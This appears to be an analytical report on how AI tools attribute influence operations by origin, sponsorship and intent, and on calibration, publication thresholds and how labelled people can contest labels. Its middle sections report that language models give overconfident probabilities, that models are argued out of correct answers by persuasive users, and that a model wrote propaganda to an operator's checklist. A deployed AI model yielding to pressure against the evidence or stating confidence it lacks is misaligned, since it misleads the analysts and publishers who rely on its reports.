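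Two annotators independently agreed about 85% of the time on credibility and 65% on intent. Part of this gap is unsurprising because they could choose any combination of five intents, which leaves more room to disagree than choosing between a few credibility labels. After the team discussed the differences and asked senior fact-checkers about the hardest cases, agreement rose above 95%. The discussion produced an agreed label for each article but no new evidence about what its author wanted.

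Modzelewski and colleagues scored models with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's flags that are right) and recall (the share of relevant articles that the model flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 60 of 500 test articles were written to change political views, and a model flags 80 articles, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 40/80 = 0.50 and its recall is 40/60 ≈ 0.67, so its F1 is about 0.57. A model that never flagged anything would classify 88% of the articles correctly, but its F1 would be 0. F1 is therefore a better measure than accuracy when a category is rare.

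The researchers tested five general-purpose language models, without giving them any examples, against small models that they had trained on 770 of the articles.

| Intent | Articles | Best general-purpose model (F1) | Best small model (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undermining the credibility of public institutions | 321 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Undermining international organisations and alliances | 234 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
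| Promoting social stereotypes or antagonisms | 222 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Changing political views | 197 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Promoting anti-scientific views | 154 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The five general-purpose models scored 0.32 to 0.74 on single intents. When marking all five intents at once, they scored 0.40 to 0.57, compared with 0.82 for the best small model.

The 0.82 is strangely high. It averages the scores for the five intents, weighted by how common each one is, yet no small model scored above 0.70 when it learned one intent at a time. Learning them together may help, because many articles have two or more, but the jump is large. The small models also read only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each article, roughly 200 words out of an average of 963. That is very little text for working out a purpose, though it may be enough to recognise a familiar kind of article. The models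 probably learned which topics and phrases went with each label in this collection, much as *Clustering Document Parts* predicts.

The general-purpose models were also at a disadvantage. They were instructed to be very conservative and to answer "No" unless they were sure, which tends to lower recall. The researchers picked models that were affordable to run, and all of them (GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3) came out between July 2024 and April 2025. Today's models would very likely do better, but they would have the same 963 words to work from. F1 here also measures agreement with fact-checkers, who were themselves guessing at authors' purposes.

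### Intent read off from falsity

Modzelewski and colleagues assume that credible content is free of malicious intent, so their annotators stopped assessing an article once they had marked it "credible". Their guidelines also count any false or manipulative text as disinformation, even if the author spread it by mistake. The researchers concede that an author's intention "can only be presumed" in most cases.

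The data set assumes that credible articles have no malicious intent, so none of its 1,016 credible articles is labeled with one. Annotators could label a disinformation article as having no intent, but they almost never did. About 36% of all the articles have at least one malicious intent, and 36.5% are disinformation. The two labels therefore mean almost the same thing in this data set, and a model that is good at spotting falsehoods can already do most of what is needed to spot malicious intent.

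Sincere mistakes fit this scheme badly. Suppose a resident misreads the budget for the container port, adds a zero and writes a furious article accusing the council of hiding a tax rise. The article is false and misleading, so an annotator would look for a malicious intent and find that "undermining the credibility of public institutions" fits, even though the resident only wanted to warn the neighbours. Modzelewski and colleagues themselves cite a 2022 finding that most people who spread fake news do not do so intentionally.

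True stories with a hidden purpose also fit the guidelines poorly. The rival port company might pay for an accurate article about overspending and publish it under an invented resident's name a week before the council votes. The article would count as credible and free of malice, as would the authentic news stories that a Russian-run network boosted on Meta's platforms. The guidelines would cover manipulation within a text, such as a quotation cut to reverse its meaning, but not manipulation that depends on who is publishing the text and why.

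The categories also mix different motives. "Promoting anti-scientific views" covers both people who sell fake remedies for money and people who attack scientists to weaken trust in Western democracies. The label describes what the article promotes, which is at best the purpose of the post, not the purpose of its operator or sponsor.

Asking models about intent does seem to help them detect disinformation. In a second experiment, Modzelewski and colleagues had each model analyse which of the five intents a text might have, and explain why. They then gave the model its own analysis, warned it that the text might hide malicious intent, and asked whether the text was disinformation. Across five English data sets, the average F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.78. F1 improved in about 90% of the comparisons, including those on articles published after the models' training data ended. The gains were larger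 in six other languages, and in Estonian F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.89.

The result is useful to fact-checkers because F1 would have penalized a model that simply became more suspicious of everything. But it is evidence about detecting falsehood, not about whether the guesses at intent were correct. A tool that inferred malice from an article's falsity and then used the malice to confirm the falsity would count the same evidence twice.

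### When the model knows the author's nationality

A labelling tool will often have information beyond the text, such as a platform's finding that an account operates from China, and this can change how a model interprets the text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with each statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. In one condition the models had no information about the author. In others they were told that the author was "a person", someone from France, China or the US, or a language model.

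When no source was named, the four models agreed with the statements, and with one another, more than 90% of the time on average. Attributing the same statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had the largest average drop, about 6 points out of 100. On international politics, the drop was about 24 points for DeepSeek and 14 for Grok 2, but under 5 for the other two.

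DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 likewise rated its agreement with a defence of universal public healthcare at 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA". Germani and Spitale think the models assume that people share their government's position, and judge the statement from that position. They consider this a shortcut learned from text rather than hostility to Chinese people, though they allow that later training to avoid controversy may contribute. The bias was absent on environmental topics, and on the war in Gaza DeepSeek agreed very slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese people.

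The experiment measured agreement, not judgements of purpose, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The assumption it exposed would still be dangerous in a tool that labels influence operations. If a model associates Chinese authors with Beijing's line, it may label an ordinary Chinese user's opinion as state messaging, or flag a dissident's sincere opinion as suspicious because it doesn't fit. Anyone using a model could have it analyse the text without the author's country first, then add the country and record how much the answer changed. Investigators may have good reasons to give origin some weight, but they should be able to see how much it affected the result.

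### DARPA's two programmes

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, has tried to automate judgements of both authorship and purpose. Its Semantic Forensics programme dealt with falsified images, video, audio and text. Turek (2019), in *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, divided the work into three tasks: detecting whether an item was falsified, checking whether its stated source was correct, and judging whether the falsifier had malicious intent. Turek defined malicious intent as falsifying media to create a negative reaction in the real world.

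Turek illustrated this with an invented story about a "violent group" protesting at the US Capitol on a rainy day, credited to reporter Bob Smith at "NewsWire". In the accompanying audio, a speaker welcomes a cheering crowd on a "beautiful spring day". The imagined system rejects the byline because Smith covers technology and the story's vocabulary doesn't match his. It classifies the story as malicious because of the many inconsistencies, the unsupported word "violent" and the false credit to a reputable agency.

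The false byline is good evidence that somebody meant to deceive, but the inconsistencies are much weaker evidence. A rushed editor who attached the wrong recording would produce several of them without any malice. None of the clues shows why the forger wanted readers to believe in a violent protest. The programme aimed to rank items by degree of malice with 70% accuracy in its first phase and 85% in its last. Turek's baseline for comparison was sentiment analysis, which measures tone. DARPA's *SemaFor* page describes an open challenge meant to continue the work, but the challenge is about detecting AI-generated images, not intent.

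The other programme, INCAS, concentrated on purpose. Kettler (2020), in *INfluence Campaign Awareness & Sensemaking (INCAS)*, wanted software to extract an author's "agenda", meaning what the author wants the reader to believe or do. In his example, a blog claims that the US is poisoning a country and should pay reparations. Software could extract that agenda fairly reliably because it is close to what the blog says, but someone living beside a polluted American base would have the same agenda as a hostile state's employee.

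Kettler left the harder inference to people. The software was to collect agendas, emotions and social grievances across platforms, and analysts were to combine them with information about actors and objectives in a model of the campaign. This is sensible because analysts may have evidence that isn't in the posts. The target for finding influence messages was an F-score (the term usually means F1) above 0.8, rising to 0.9. As with MALINT, the correct answers would come from human labels.

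DARPA (2021) announced the research teams for its INCAS programme that September. On its *INCAS* page, which now lists the programme as complete, DARPA calls analysts' confidence assessments ad hoc and subjective and promises tools with "quantified confidence". Models are often overconfident, so their confidence figures need testing against outcomes.

### X-Troll and its explanations

*X-Troll* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that infers affiliation from an account's posts. It decides whether the account is a state-sponsored troll and, if so, which of three known campaigns, two Russian and one Chinese, it belongs to. The correct labels came from Twitter's takedowns, which covered 358 troll accounts in the data, so the system can at best reproduce Twitter's attributions.

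X-Troll adds several small trained components to a language model. One detects evaluative language, two detect propaganda and its techniques, and another learns the features of known trolls. The best version had an F1 of 0.65 at detecting trolls without any examples and 0.72 with five, against 0.52 and 0.62 for GPT-4. X-Troll also highlights the words that most influenced its decision, and a language model uses them to explain the account's manipulation strategy.

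X-Troll's explanations make the system easier to check, but they can also make a wrong label more persuasive. Tian and colleagues report one case in which the system classified a genuine user as a troll after highlighting phrases such as "human civilization" in ordinary writing about geopolitics. The researchers rated explanations for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, but an explanation could do well on all four and still describe a strategy the account's owner never had.

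Tian and colleagues also infer purpose from the system's internal workings. The components received different weights for each campaign, and the researchers treat this as insight into the states' "strategic doctrines". The weights show which features helped to sort these accounts. The data for one of the Russian campaigns came from just 31 trolls, whose writing may reflect their managers' habits or the topics they were assigned.

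### Instructions left in the text

Operators occasionally reveal their purpose in the text by accident. In *Propaganda Forensics* (August 2026), Icard, Vuichard and colleagues examined 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that posed as news outlets. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, and Insikt Group, a private research team, had attributed the sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues relied on that attribution and studied how the operators had produced the articles.

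Traces of the AI model's instructions remained on 50 of the 84 sites. One article, about Jeffrey Epstein, contained a ten-point checklist of how the model had followed its instructions. These included rewriting a source article in French, removing references to other media, condemning France's president and Ukraine's leaders, and talking positively about Vladimir Putin. According to the model's output, the source had not mentioned the French economy, so the model had added a criticism of global economic systems instead.

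The checklist is direct evidence of what the operator wanted the articles to do, and much stronger evidence than a classifier could get from their tone. It is the model's summary of its instructions and comes from a single article, so it might be incomplete or slightly garbled. But Icard and colleagues found 115 cases in which a model had commented on its task in the published text, including a note that the original article had not mentioned Macron. The articles also quoted people about a third as often as a comparison set from the French press, as one would expect if the operators had told the model to leave out other media. A language model searched for the comments and nobody checked its results against human judgements, so the counts are approximate.

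Icard and colleagues also tried to identify which model had written the articles. They relied on the fact that language models, when asked to rewrite a text, tend to change it less if it was written by AI than if it was written by a human. Insikt Group had named three models from Meta's Llama 3 family as the most likely, and all three changed the suspect articles less than the French press articles. So did two models from the Mistral family, and the difference was largest for Mistral's own model. The test therefore supports Insikt Group's suspicion but does not confirm it.

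Even a certain answer would have identified the software but not its users, since anyone can download these models. The instructions are better evidence about the operators, but they don't include a reason. Someone who wanted to damage support for Ukraine in France could have written them, and so could a contractor who had promised a client a certain number of pro-Putin articles a week. Operators can also remove such evidence by having a program delete the model's comments before publication.

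## Calibration and the threshold for publishing a label

An AI tool that labels influence operations often gives a probability with its guess, such as an 80% chance that the accounts behind a set of articles work for a foreign government. A publisher can rely on that number only if guesses given an 80% chance turn out to be right about 80% of the time. Statisticians call this property calibration.

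### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated if, for every probability c that it states,

P(label is right, given a stated probability of c) = c.

Suppose a monitoring company issues 100 labels, each with 80% confidence, and investigators later establish that 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The company is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The Brier score measures the same labels one by one. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each right label adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so

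Brier score = 0.60 × 0.04 + 0.40 × 0.64 = 0.28.

Lower scores are better. If the company had stated 60%, it would have scored 0.24. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the company's labels scored.

Real systems state many different probabilities. Researchers usually sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

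ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. The average can hide the errors that matter most to a publisher. Suppose the company assesses 1,000 networks, giving 100 of them an 80% chance of state direction and the other 900 a 2% chance. Sixty of the 100 and 18 of the 900 turn out to be state-directed. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.02, which looks excellent. But the company would publish only the 100 labels at 80%, and 40 of those are wrong.

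A system can also be perfectly calibrated and useless. If 20 of 100 networks are state-directed, a system that gives every network a 20% chance is calibrated, but it doesn't help investigators decide where to look. Another system might give an 80% chance to 20 networks, 16 of which are state-directed, and a 5% chance to the other 80, four of which are. It is also calibrated, and far more informative. The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16 for the first system and 0.07 for the second.

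### The confidence that language models state

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on six sets of questions, after committing to their analysis in advance. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

One question set, LifeEval, varies the difficulty of a question without changing its subject. Given a person's sex and minimum age, the model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the real figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 80.5%, and the real figure was 92.0%. Psychologists have long observed this pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence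 on easy ones in people, and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence changes much less with difficulty than accuracy does.

Working out who sponsors a covert network is hard, so overconfidence probably carries over to it, but the size of the gap does not. LifeEval has a table of true odds, which the models may have seen in training, and attribution has nothing similar. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The five sold as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on LifeEval, against 0.150 for the others, so newer models may well do better.

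Models can be well calibrated when they have good reference cases. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) had them estimate how often an AI agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given other agents' results on the same tasks. The two frontier models had expected calibration errors between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. But an investigator looking at a new network rarely has a list of similar networks whose sponsors are known.

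A smaller test is closer to attribution because the models had to work out who wrote a text. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three students' answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old wrote formally, and the 45-year-old mentioned season tickets for ice hockey. Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of the answers correctly. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 did about as well as guessing, yet their average confidence was 73% to 88%.

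Stated confidence was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. It rose with correctness only for Claude Fable 5, and only slightly (a correlation of 0.12). GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no detectable relationship, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to a system that always states the base rate. When it answered without any context, its average confidence was 64% and it was right 63% of the time, but its confidence in a single answer didn't help show whether that answer was right.

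Lee then removed the list of ages and had Claude Fable 5 estimate the writer's age. It was right only 26% of the time, even though Lee counted any guess within three years as correct. In the matching task, with the list, it had identified the 17-year-old's answer 33 times out of 36. A labelling tool that offers a model a choice of "Russia, China or Iran" makes the question easier in the same way, and the true answer may not be among the options.

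Lee's figures are not error rates for attribution. The study used three short texts, chosen because their style conflicted with the writers' ages, and did not test human readers for comparison. But the test resembles attribution in the most important respect, because operators who pose as locals also choose a style that conflicts with who they are.

Users can make a model's confidence less reliable by arguing with it. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) sent a small model persuasive objections to its answers. Its expected calibration error rose by 10 to 20 percentage points on three sets of questions, and it changed many more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Larger models may resist better, but an analyst who is convinced that Moscow runs a network could still persuade a model to agree. A careful team would record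 the model's first answer before anyone argued with it.

### Tests on cyberattacks

Researchers have tested models more directly on cyberattacks than on influence operations. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested three models using 350 reports about attacks by 86 hacking groups. The models correctly named the group a report was about in 87% to 89% of cases. When given a group's name and description, they correctly identified its country 70% to 78% of the time.

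Mezzi and colleagues could measure calibration only for GPT-4o, using the probabilities it assigned to its own words. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.19 for naming the country. Showing the model worked examples raised this to 0.38, and further training on similar answers raised it to 0.35. For the type of group (criminal, state or spy), which is the closest question to state direction, the ECE was 0.45. That figure may be misleading, because the other two models were right about the type only 2% of the time, far less often than guessing would be. Their wording may not have matched the answer key.

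This test shows how well 2024's models could read and recall other people's attributions. The reports already discussed the culprits, and the correct answers were conclusions that security researchers had published. The models did not have to work out who was responsible, which someone investigating a new network must do.

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review, found that the field largely lacked standard benchmarks, tests against deliberate deception and comparisons with human analysts. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) includes tasks such as spotting false flags and weighing evidence. It scores the latter with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that match a reference answer, so a model that argued well in different words would lose marks. Nobody seems to have published a calibration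 test for influence operations that covers origin, state direction and purpose.

### Why calibration is hard to check

Calibration is hard to check mainly because few attributions are ever settled. If the monitoring company had learned the truth about only ten of its 80% labels and six had proved right, a perfectly calibrated company would still do that badly or worse about 12% of the time by luck, so it could not conclude much. *Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for suspected foreign-state origin in nearly twenty years of Korean news comments, hardly any of which are likely to have a confirmed author.

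Researchers therefore rely on the platforms' decisions. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) explicitly assumes that Twitter had found every campaign on the topics it studied, and every account in each campaign. If Twitter had missed some accounts, a detector that correctly flagged them would be scored as wrong. *Manufactured Divisiveness* (2026) takes seven campaigns from the same archive but makes no attribution claims. *Beyond Content* (2026) cites earlier detectors of state-sponsored accounts with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.99. Like X-Troll's scores, these measure agreement with earlier labels, so if one label in ten is wrong, a detector that agrees with all of them is right only 90% of the time.

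Mannocci and colleagues note that when there is no list, researchers may check a suspected group by other signs, such as how bot-like its members seem. That is a weak check, because Botometer has wrongly rated some members of Congress and Nobel laureates as likely bots.

Known operations are also unusual, because many were run by careless people who reused text or logged in from the office. Cases with a settled attribution are an even narrower selection, because somebody had to leak documents, confess or face prosecution. A system that looks calibrated on the Internet Research Agency's accounts could be badly overconfident about a more careful operation.

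Operators also read the reports. Once a company explains that it identified operators by their Simplified Chinese prompts, they can switch to English, and others can write in Simplified Chinese to frame them. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out that hackers plant false flags and borrow other groups' tools, and that a single well-supported attribution can take an analyst weeks. Last year's accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to this year's, and measuring it again takes a lot of analysts' time.

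### Partial remedies

Leaked and confessed cases come closest to providing known answers. An evaluator can give a system the evidence that was available before the leak or confession, ask for its probabilities, and compare them with what was revealed. The test works only if the system has not been exposed to the answer, which rules out famous cases for any model trained after they broke. It is also better to test each claim separately, because a leak may settle one and leave the others open.

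A simulated campaign can be used to test a labelling tool because the correct answers are known from the start. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a social platform with up to 100,000 agents, some of them ordinary users and others covert operators who follow private guidance from a hidden manager. The manager can change that guidance during the campaign, and the system records every actor, objective and action. An evaluator could hide these records, have a labelling tool assess the accounts, and check its answers on coordination, direction and even purpose.

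Olejnik and colleagues built the platform to measure how campaigns change simulated opinion, and they leave claims about the real world to later research. A tool calibrated on the platform might not be calibrated on X. For example, the researchers decide how common operations are in the simulation, and ordinary users written by a model may resemble one another far more than people do. That resemblance defeated the detectors in *TeleTwin*'s simulation.

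Blind retests can expose unreliable labels even when the correct answer is unknown. An organisation can give the same evidence to a second analyst, or to the same model in a new session, without revealing the first conclusion. Mezzi and colleagues asked each model the same questions ten times, with settings meant to make the answers identical, and the scores still varied slightly. Disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong or that the evidence is thin, but agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct, because two analysts can share an assumption and a model can repeat the same mistake.

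Before publishing a label, an organisation can also record a probability for each claim and what would settle it. The Defense Intelligence Agency failed to keep this kind of record in the 1970s. Most claims will never be settled, so the organisation could add forecasts that can be checked, such as "Another platform will tie these accounts to the same firm within a year." *Scalable Delphi* tested its models on questions with checkable answers because their estimates of the risks it was concerned with could not be checked. Accuracy on checkable questions is only indirect evidence of accuracy on the others, and another platform may agree only because it copied the first one's finding.

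With enough settled forecasts, the team should also check each group of accounts separately. If 45 of 50 labels on Russian-language accounts prove right but only 35 of 50 on Serbian-language ones, the labels are right 80% of the time overall, but those on Serbian-language accounts are three times as likely to be wrong as those on Russian-language accounts.

### Declining to attribute

A system that isn't sure can abstain. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (Williams, Sobey and Karafili, 2026) studies software that attributes malicious programs to hacking groups. An ordinary classifier must choose one of the groups it was trained on. When the researchers left the Gorgon Group, which experts suspect is based in Pakistan, out of the training data, the classifier assigned many of that group's programs to two groups suspected of being Russian.

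Williams and colleagues instead trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each group and applied them in order of reliability. If none accepted a program, it stayed unlabelled. In a test where all 12 groups were known, the strictest version made 87% fewer wrong attributions than the ordinary classifier, but also 14% fewer correct ones.

In the hardest test, 87% of the programs came from 60 groups that the system had never seen, and it left 94% of those programs unlabelled. At these rates, 870 of every 1,000 programs would come from unseen groups, and the system would wrongly give about 52 of them a known group's name. It would also label 70% of the other 130 programs, or 91. Even if all 91 labels were right, only 64% of the 143 names would be correct. Williams and colleagues report a precision of 92%, which at one point they describe as applying to programs from known groups. A defender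 who receives a name doesn't know whether the program came from a known group, so they need the lower figure.

Formal guarantees can mislead in a similar way. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) adjusts when software declines to match a security alert to an attack technique, so that false attributions stay within a limit. The limit applies to wrong labels as a share of all alerts, including those the software leaves unlabelled. A 5% limit on 1,000 alerts would allow 50 wrong labels, so if the software labelled only 100 alerts and passed the rest to analysts, half of its labels could be wrong. Publishers should instead limit the share of issued labels that are wrong. The paper reports that share but does not guarantee a limit on it.

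Letting a language model decide when to abstain is less reliable. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o abstained on 85% of the factual questions it had answered wrongly, but also on 65% of those it had answered correctly. In Lee's study, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to assign ages in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer them from an anonymous text. DeepSeek V4, the least accurate model, never refused.

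### When to publish

How sure a publisher should be before publishing a label depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the calibrated probability that a label is right, C_FP the harm from a false label, and C_FN the harm from a missed operation.

Expected cost of publishing = (1 − p) × C_FP

Expected cost of staying silent = p × C_FN

Publishing is better when (1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN. Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the rule is to publish only if

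p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a false label does nine times as much harm as a missed operation, publishing is justified only when p, the probability that the label is correct, exceeds 0.9. At p = 0.8, counting the harm of a missed operation as 1, the expected harm is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from publishing and 0.8 from staying silent. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, p would only need to exceed 0.5.

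The rule fails if p is not calibrated. Suppose publishing a false label does twice as much harm as withholding a correct one, so the threshold is about 0.67. The labels to which the monitoring company assigns 80% probability pass, but only 60% of them are right. Publishing 100 of these labels would include 40 false ones and do 80 units of harm, while publishing none would withhold 60 correct ones and do 60 units.

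C_FN should include only the harm that publication would prevent. A label may do little to stop an operation that nobody has noticed, and could bring it an audience. If publishing would prevent only 0.1 units of harm and a false label would cause 9, the threshold rises to 9/9.1, or almost 99%. Many exposed networks had almost no audience, so there may often be little harm to prevent.

The probability also has to cover every claim in the label. The earlier example label, which claimed origin, state direction and an election purpose, had a probability of about 0.38, too low for publication even if both mistakes were equally harmful. The claim about origin alone had a probability of 0.9. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) argues that analysts should be able to describe a set of incidents as one manipulation process before they know the sponsor. Waiting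 for complete proof of the sponsor can let an effective operation continue, but treating every hostile narrative as a threat makes ordinary debate a security matter. Publishing the well-supported claim and leaving the sponsor blank avoids much of this dilemma.

Further investigation is often better than either publishing or staying silent. If a false label counts as a loss of 9, a missed operation as 1, and an investigation that settles the question as 0.5, then investigating has the lowest expected loss whenever p, the probability that the label is correct, is between 0.5 and about 0.94. Real investigations don't always settle the question, which narrows the range.

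### Who sets the costs

The two costs are value judgements, which someone makes even if they are never discussed. A developer who sets a tool to label everything above 50% probability has in effect decided that accusing an innocent person is no worse than missing an operation.

Publishers are badly placed to make this judgement alone. A platform loses little when it wrongly suspends an ordinary user, a monitoring company makes money from findings, and a government may want to accuse a rival. The person falsely labelled bears most of C_FP. Publishers could reduce the problem by setting the costs before a case arises, when nobody knows whom the choice will help, and by letting people outside the organisation take part.

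Canada has debated who should decide whether to warn voters about election interference. Under its election protocol, a panel of public servants decides. The Government of Canada's assessment, *Findings and recommendations*, advised keeping the high threshold and the rule that the panel decides by consensus. Consensus raises the threshold further because even the most doubtful member has to agree. Some critics wanted former judges or political leaders on the panel instead, or complained that the elections agency had no seat. Others thought any warning would do more harm than good, however probable the interference.

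The US government has separated the credibility of the evidence from the decision to notify the public. ODNI's archived *Process Overview Executive Branch Public Notification* describes convening a group to assess credibility when relevant intelligence turns up. Officials also consider how specific the information is, whether publishing it would expose sources, and whether publication can be expected to make the operation less effective.

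### Alerts and accusations

An internal alert and a public accusation need different thresholds because their errors do different amounts of harm. A false alert may waste an hour of an analyst's time, while a missed one may leave an operation running for months. If a false alert does a ninth as much harm as a miss, the alert threshold is 1/9 ÷ (1/9 + 1) = 0.1. An alert at 15% probability is therefore reasonable, although a public accusation would be indefensible. Williams and colleagues similarly recommend that their classifiers favor broad coverage for exploratory work and high precision when the result leads directly to action.

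The US Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors makes the same distinction in a policy last updated in November 2022. The department will publicly identify a foreign influence operation only when it can attribute the operation to a foreign government "with high confidence". The policy has separate grounds for alerting victims, technology companies and congressional committees, and none of these mentions a confidence level. It also bars partisan considerations and warns that disclosure can amplify the foreign government's message or harm the victim again. "High confidence" describes the evidence, though, so a publisher who copied this rule would still need to choose a minimum probability.

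A low threshold is safe only while the alert stays internal and a person reviews it. If the platform's software automatically hides the posts of every account rated above 10%, up to nine in ten of those users could be innocent, and they would be penalized even without a public accusation. The uncertainty in an alert can also get lost when companies share it. If one company sends another a list of accounts with a 15% chance of being state-run, the second may remove them all because a trusted partner flagged them. Sending the probability and the evidence with the list would make that mistake less likely.

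## How a label can be contested and corrected

Even if they are perfectly calibrated, labels published at 95% probability are wrong one time in 20, and the people they describe often know something the publisher does not. Contestability is a labeled person's ability to find out about the label, see the basis for it, challenge it and have it corrected.

Suppose Marta, a nurse, is one of the twenty emigrants who each post independently about the container port. A platform suspends all twenty accounts and announces that it has removed a foreign state's network. She needs five things to clear her name.

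- **Notice:** The platform tells her that it has labelled her account and which claims the label makes. Otherwise she may learn of it from a cousin who reads the paper, or not at all.
- **Reasons:** The platform explains what each claim rests on. She can't answer "platform manipulation", but she can answer "twenty accounts in one city posted about the port within the same hour".
- **Access to evidence:** She sees enough of the record to find a mistake in it. With the dates, she could show that the twenty always posted just after the town's newspaper had put a story online.
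- **Outside review:** Someone other than the labeller examines the evidence and can overturn the label.
- **A correction that reaches the audience:** The people who read that she worked for a foreign state learn that she did not.

Notice matters most in practice, because the other four are useless to someone who doesn't know about the label. Hamilton 68, for example, didn't publish its list, so nobody on it could have asked for reasons.

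### What platforms owe their users in the EU

The EU's *Digital Services Act* comes closest to providing all five. Article 17 requires a platform to send a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a user's content, stops payments or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke and how to challenge the decision. It must also disclose any use of software to detect the content or decide the case.

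Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that the user's conduct did not warrant it, and it may not use software alone to decide complaints. Under Article 21, the user can also go to a certified dispute settlement body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The platform pays the body's fees if it loses, but it does not have to follow the ruling, and the user can still go to court.

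These rules apply to restrictions, and a label is a description. If a platform puts "linked to a foreign state" under Marta's name but leaves her posts and their reach alone, it has arguably imposed no restriction listed in Article 17, in which case she has no right to a statement of reasons. If it suspends her, she gets the statement, but the stated ground may be only that she used a false identity. She could prove that Marta is her real name, win back the account and still find the announcement about a foreign state's network online, because the dispute body would have ruled only on the suspension.

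A right to reasons is also narrower than a right to evidence. EU data protection law would let Marta request her own login records but would not give her those of the other nineteen people, and the claim that the accounts were coordinated depends on comparing all twenty.

The act protects users in the EU and exempts small companies from Articles 20 and 21. An American whose account was wrongly among the 13,000 that X suspended before the 2026 midterms could not have relied on the act.

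### Sanctions and the courts

The EU imposes its most severe penalties on people it accuses of information manipulation on Russia's behalf. Rules adopted in October 2024 allow it to sanction anyone who takes part in, supports or "otherwise facilitates" such activity. The Council of the EU's *Russia's FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026) announced on 16 November that member governments had added 30 people and one organisation to the sanctions list for actions on behalf of Russia that threatened democracy, stability or security.

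The EU added Jacques Baud, a former Swiss colonel who lives in Brussels, to its sanctions list in December 2025. The law professor Bernhard Wegener describes the procedure in *The EU Sanctions against Jacques Baud* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). The member governments decide unanimously and in private, without first hearing the person concerned, and the sanctions take effect on publication. The sanctions froze Baud's assets, prohibited others from paying him and barred him from entering or crossing EU countries, so he has no lawful route home to Switzerland.

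The stated reasons, only a few lines long, describe Baud as a regular guest on "pro-Russian" programmes and a "mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda", and cite his claim that Ukraine orchestrated its own invasion to join NATO. Wegener, who opposes the sanctions, accepts that these allegations are at least partly accurate but objects that no public document explains how Baud's statements are connected with the Russian government. Swissinfo likewise notes that, apart from the television appearances, the EU does not accuse Baud of institutional ties to Russia. The published case against him is therefore based largely on his agreement with Russia's message.

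EU judges have in the past required more than agreement with Russian views. In 2022 the General Court upheld a broadcasting ban on the channel RT France, citing the Russian leadership's continuous direct or indirect control of it. In 2017 it upheld sanctions on Dmitry Kiselev, the head of a Russian state news agency, but held that "supporters" of Russian propaganda must remain a narrowly defined group. A retired analyst in Brussels seems very different from both. But the Council may hold unpublished evidence that a court could find sufficient.

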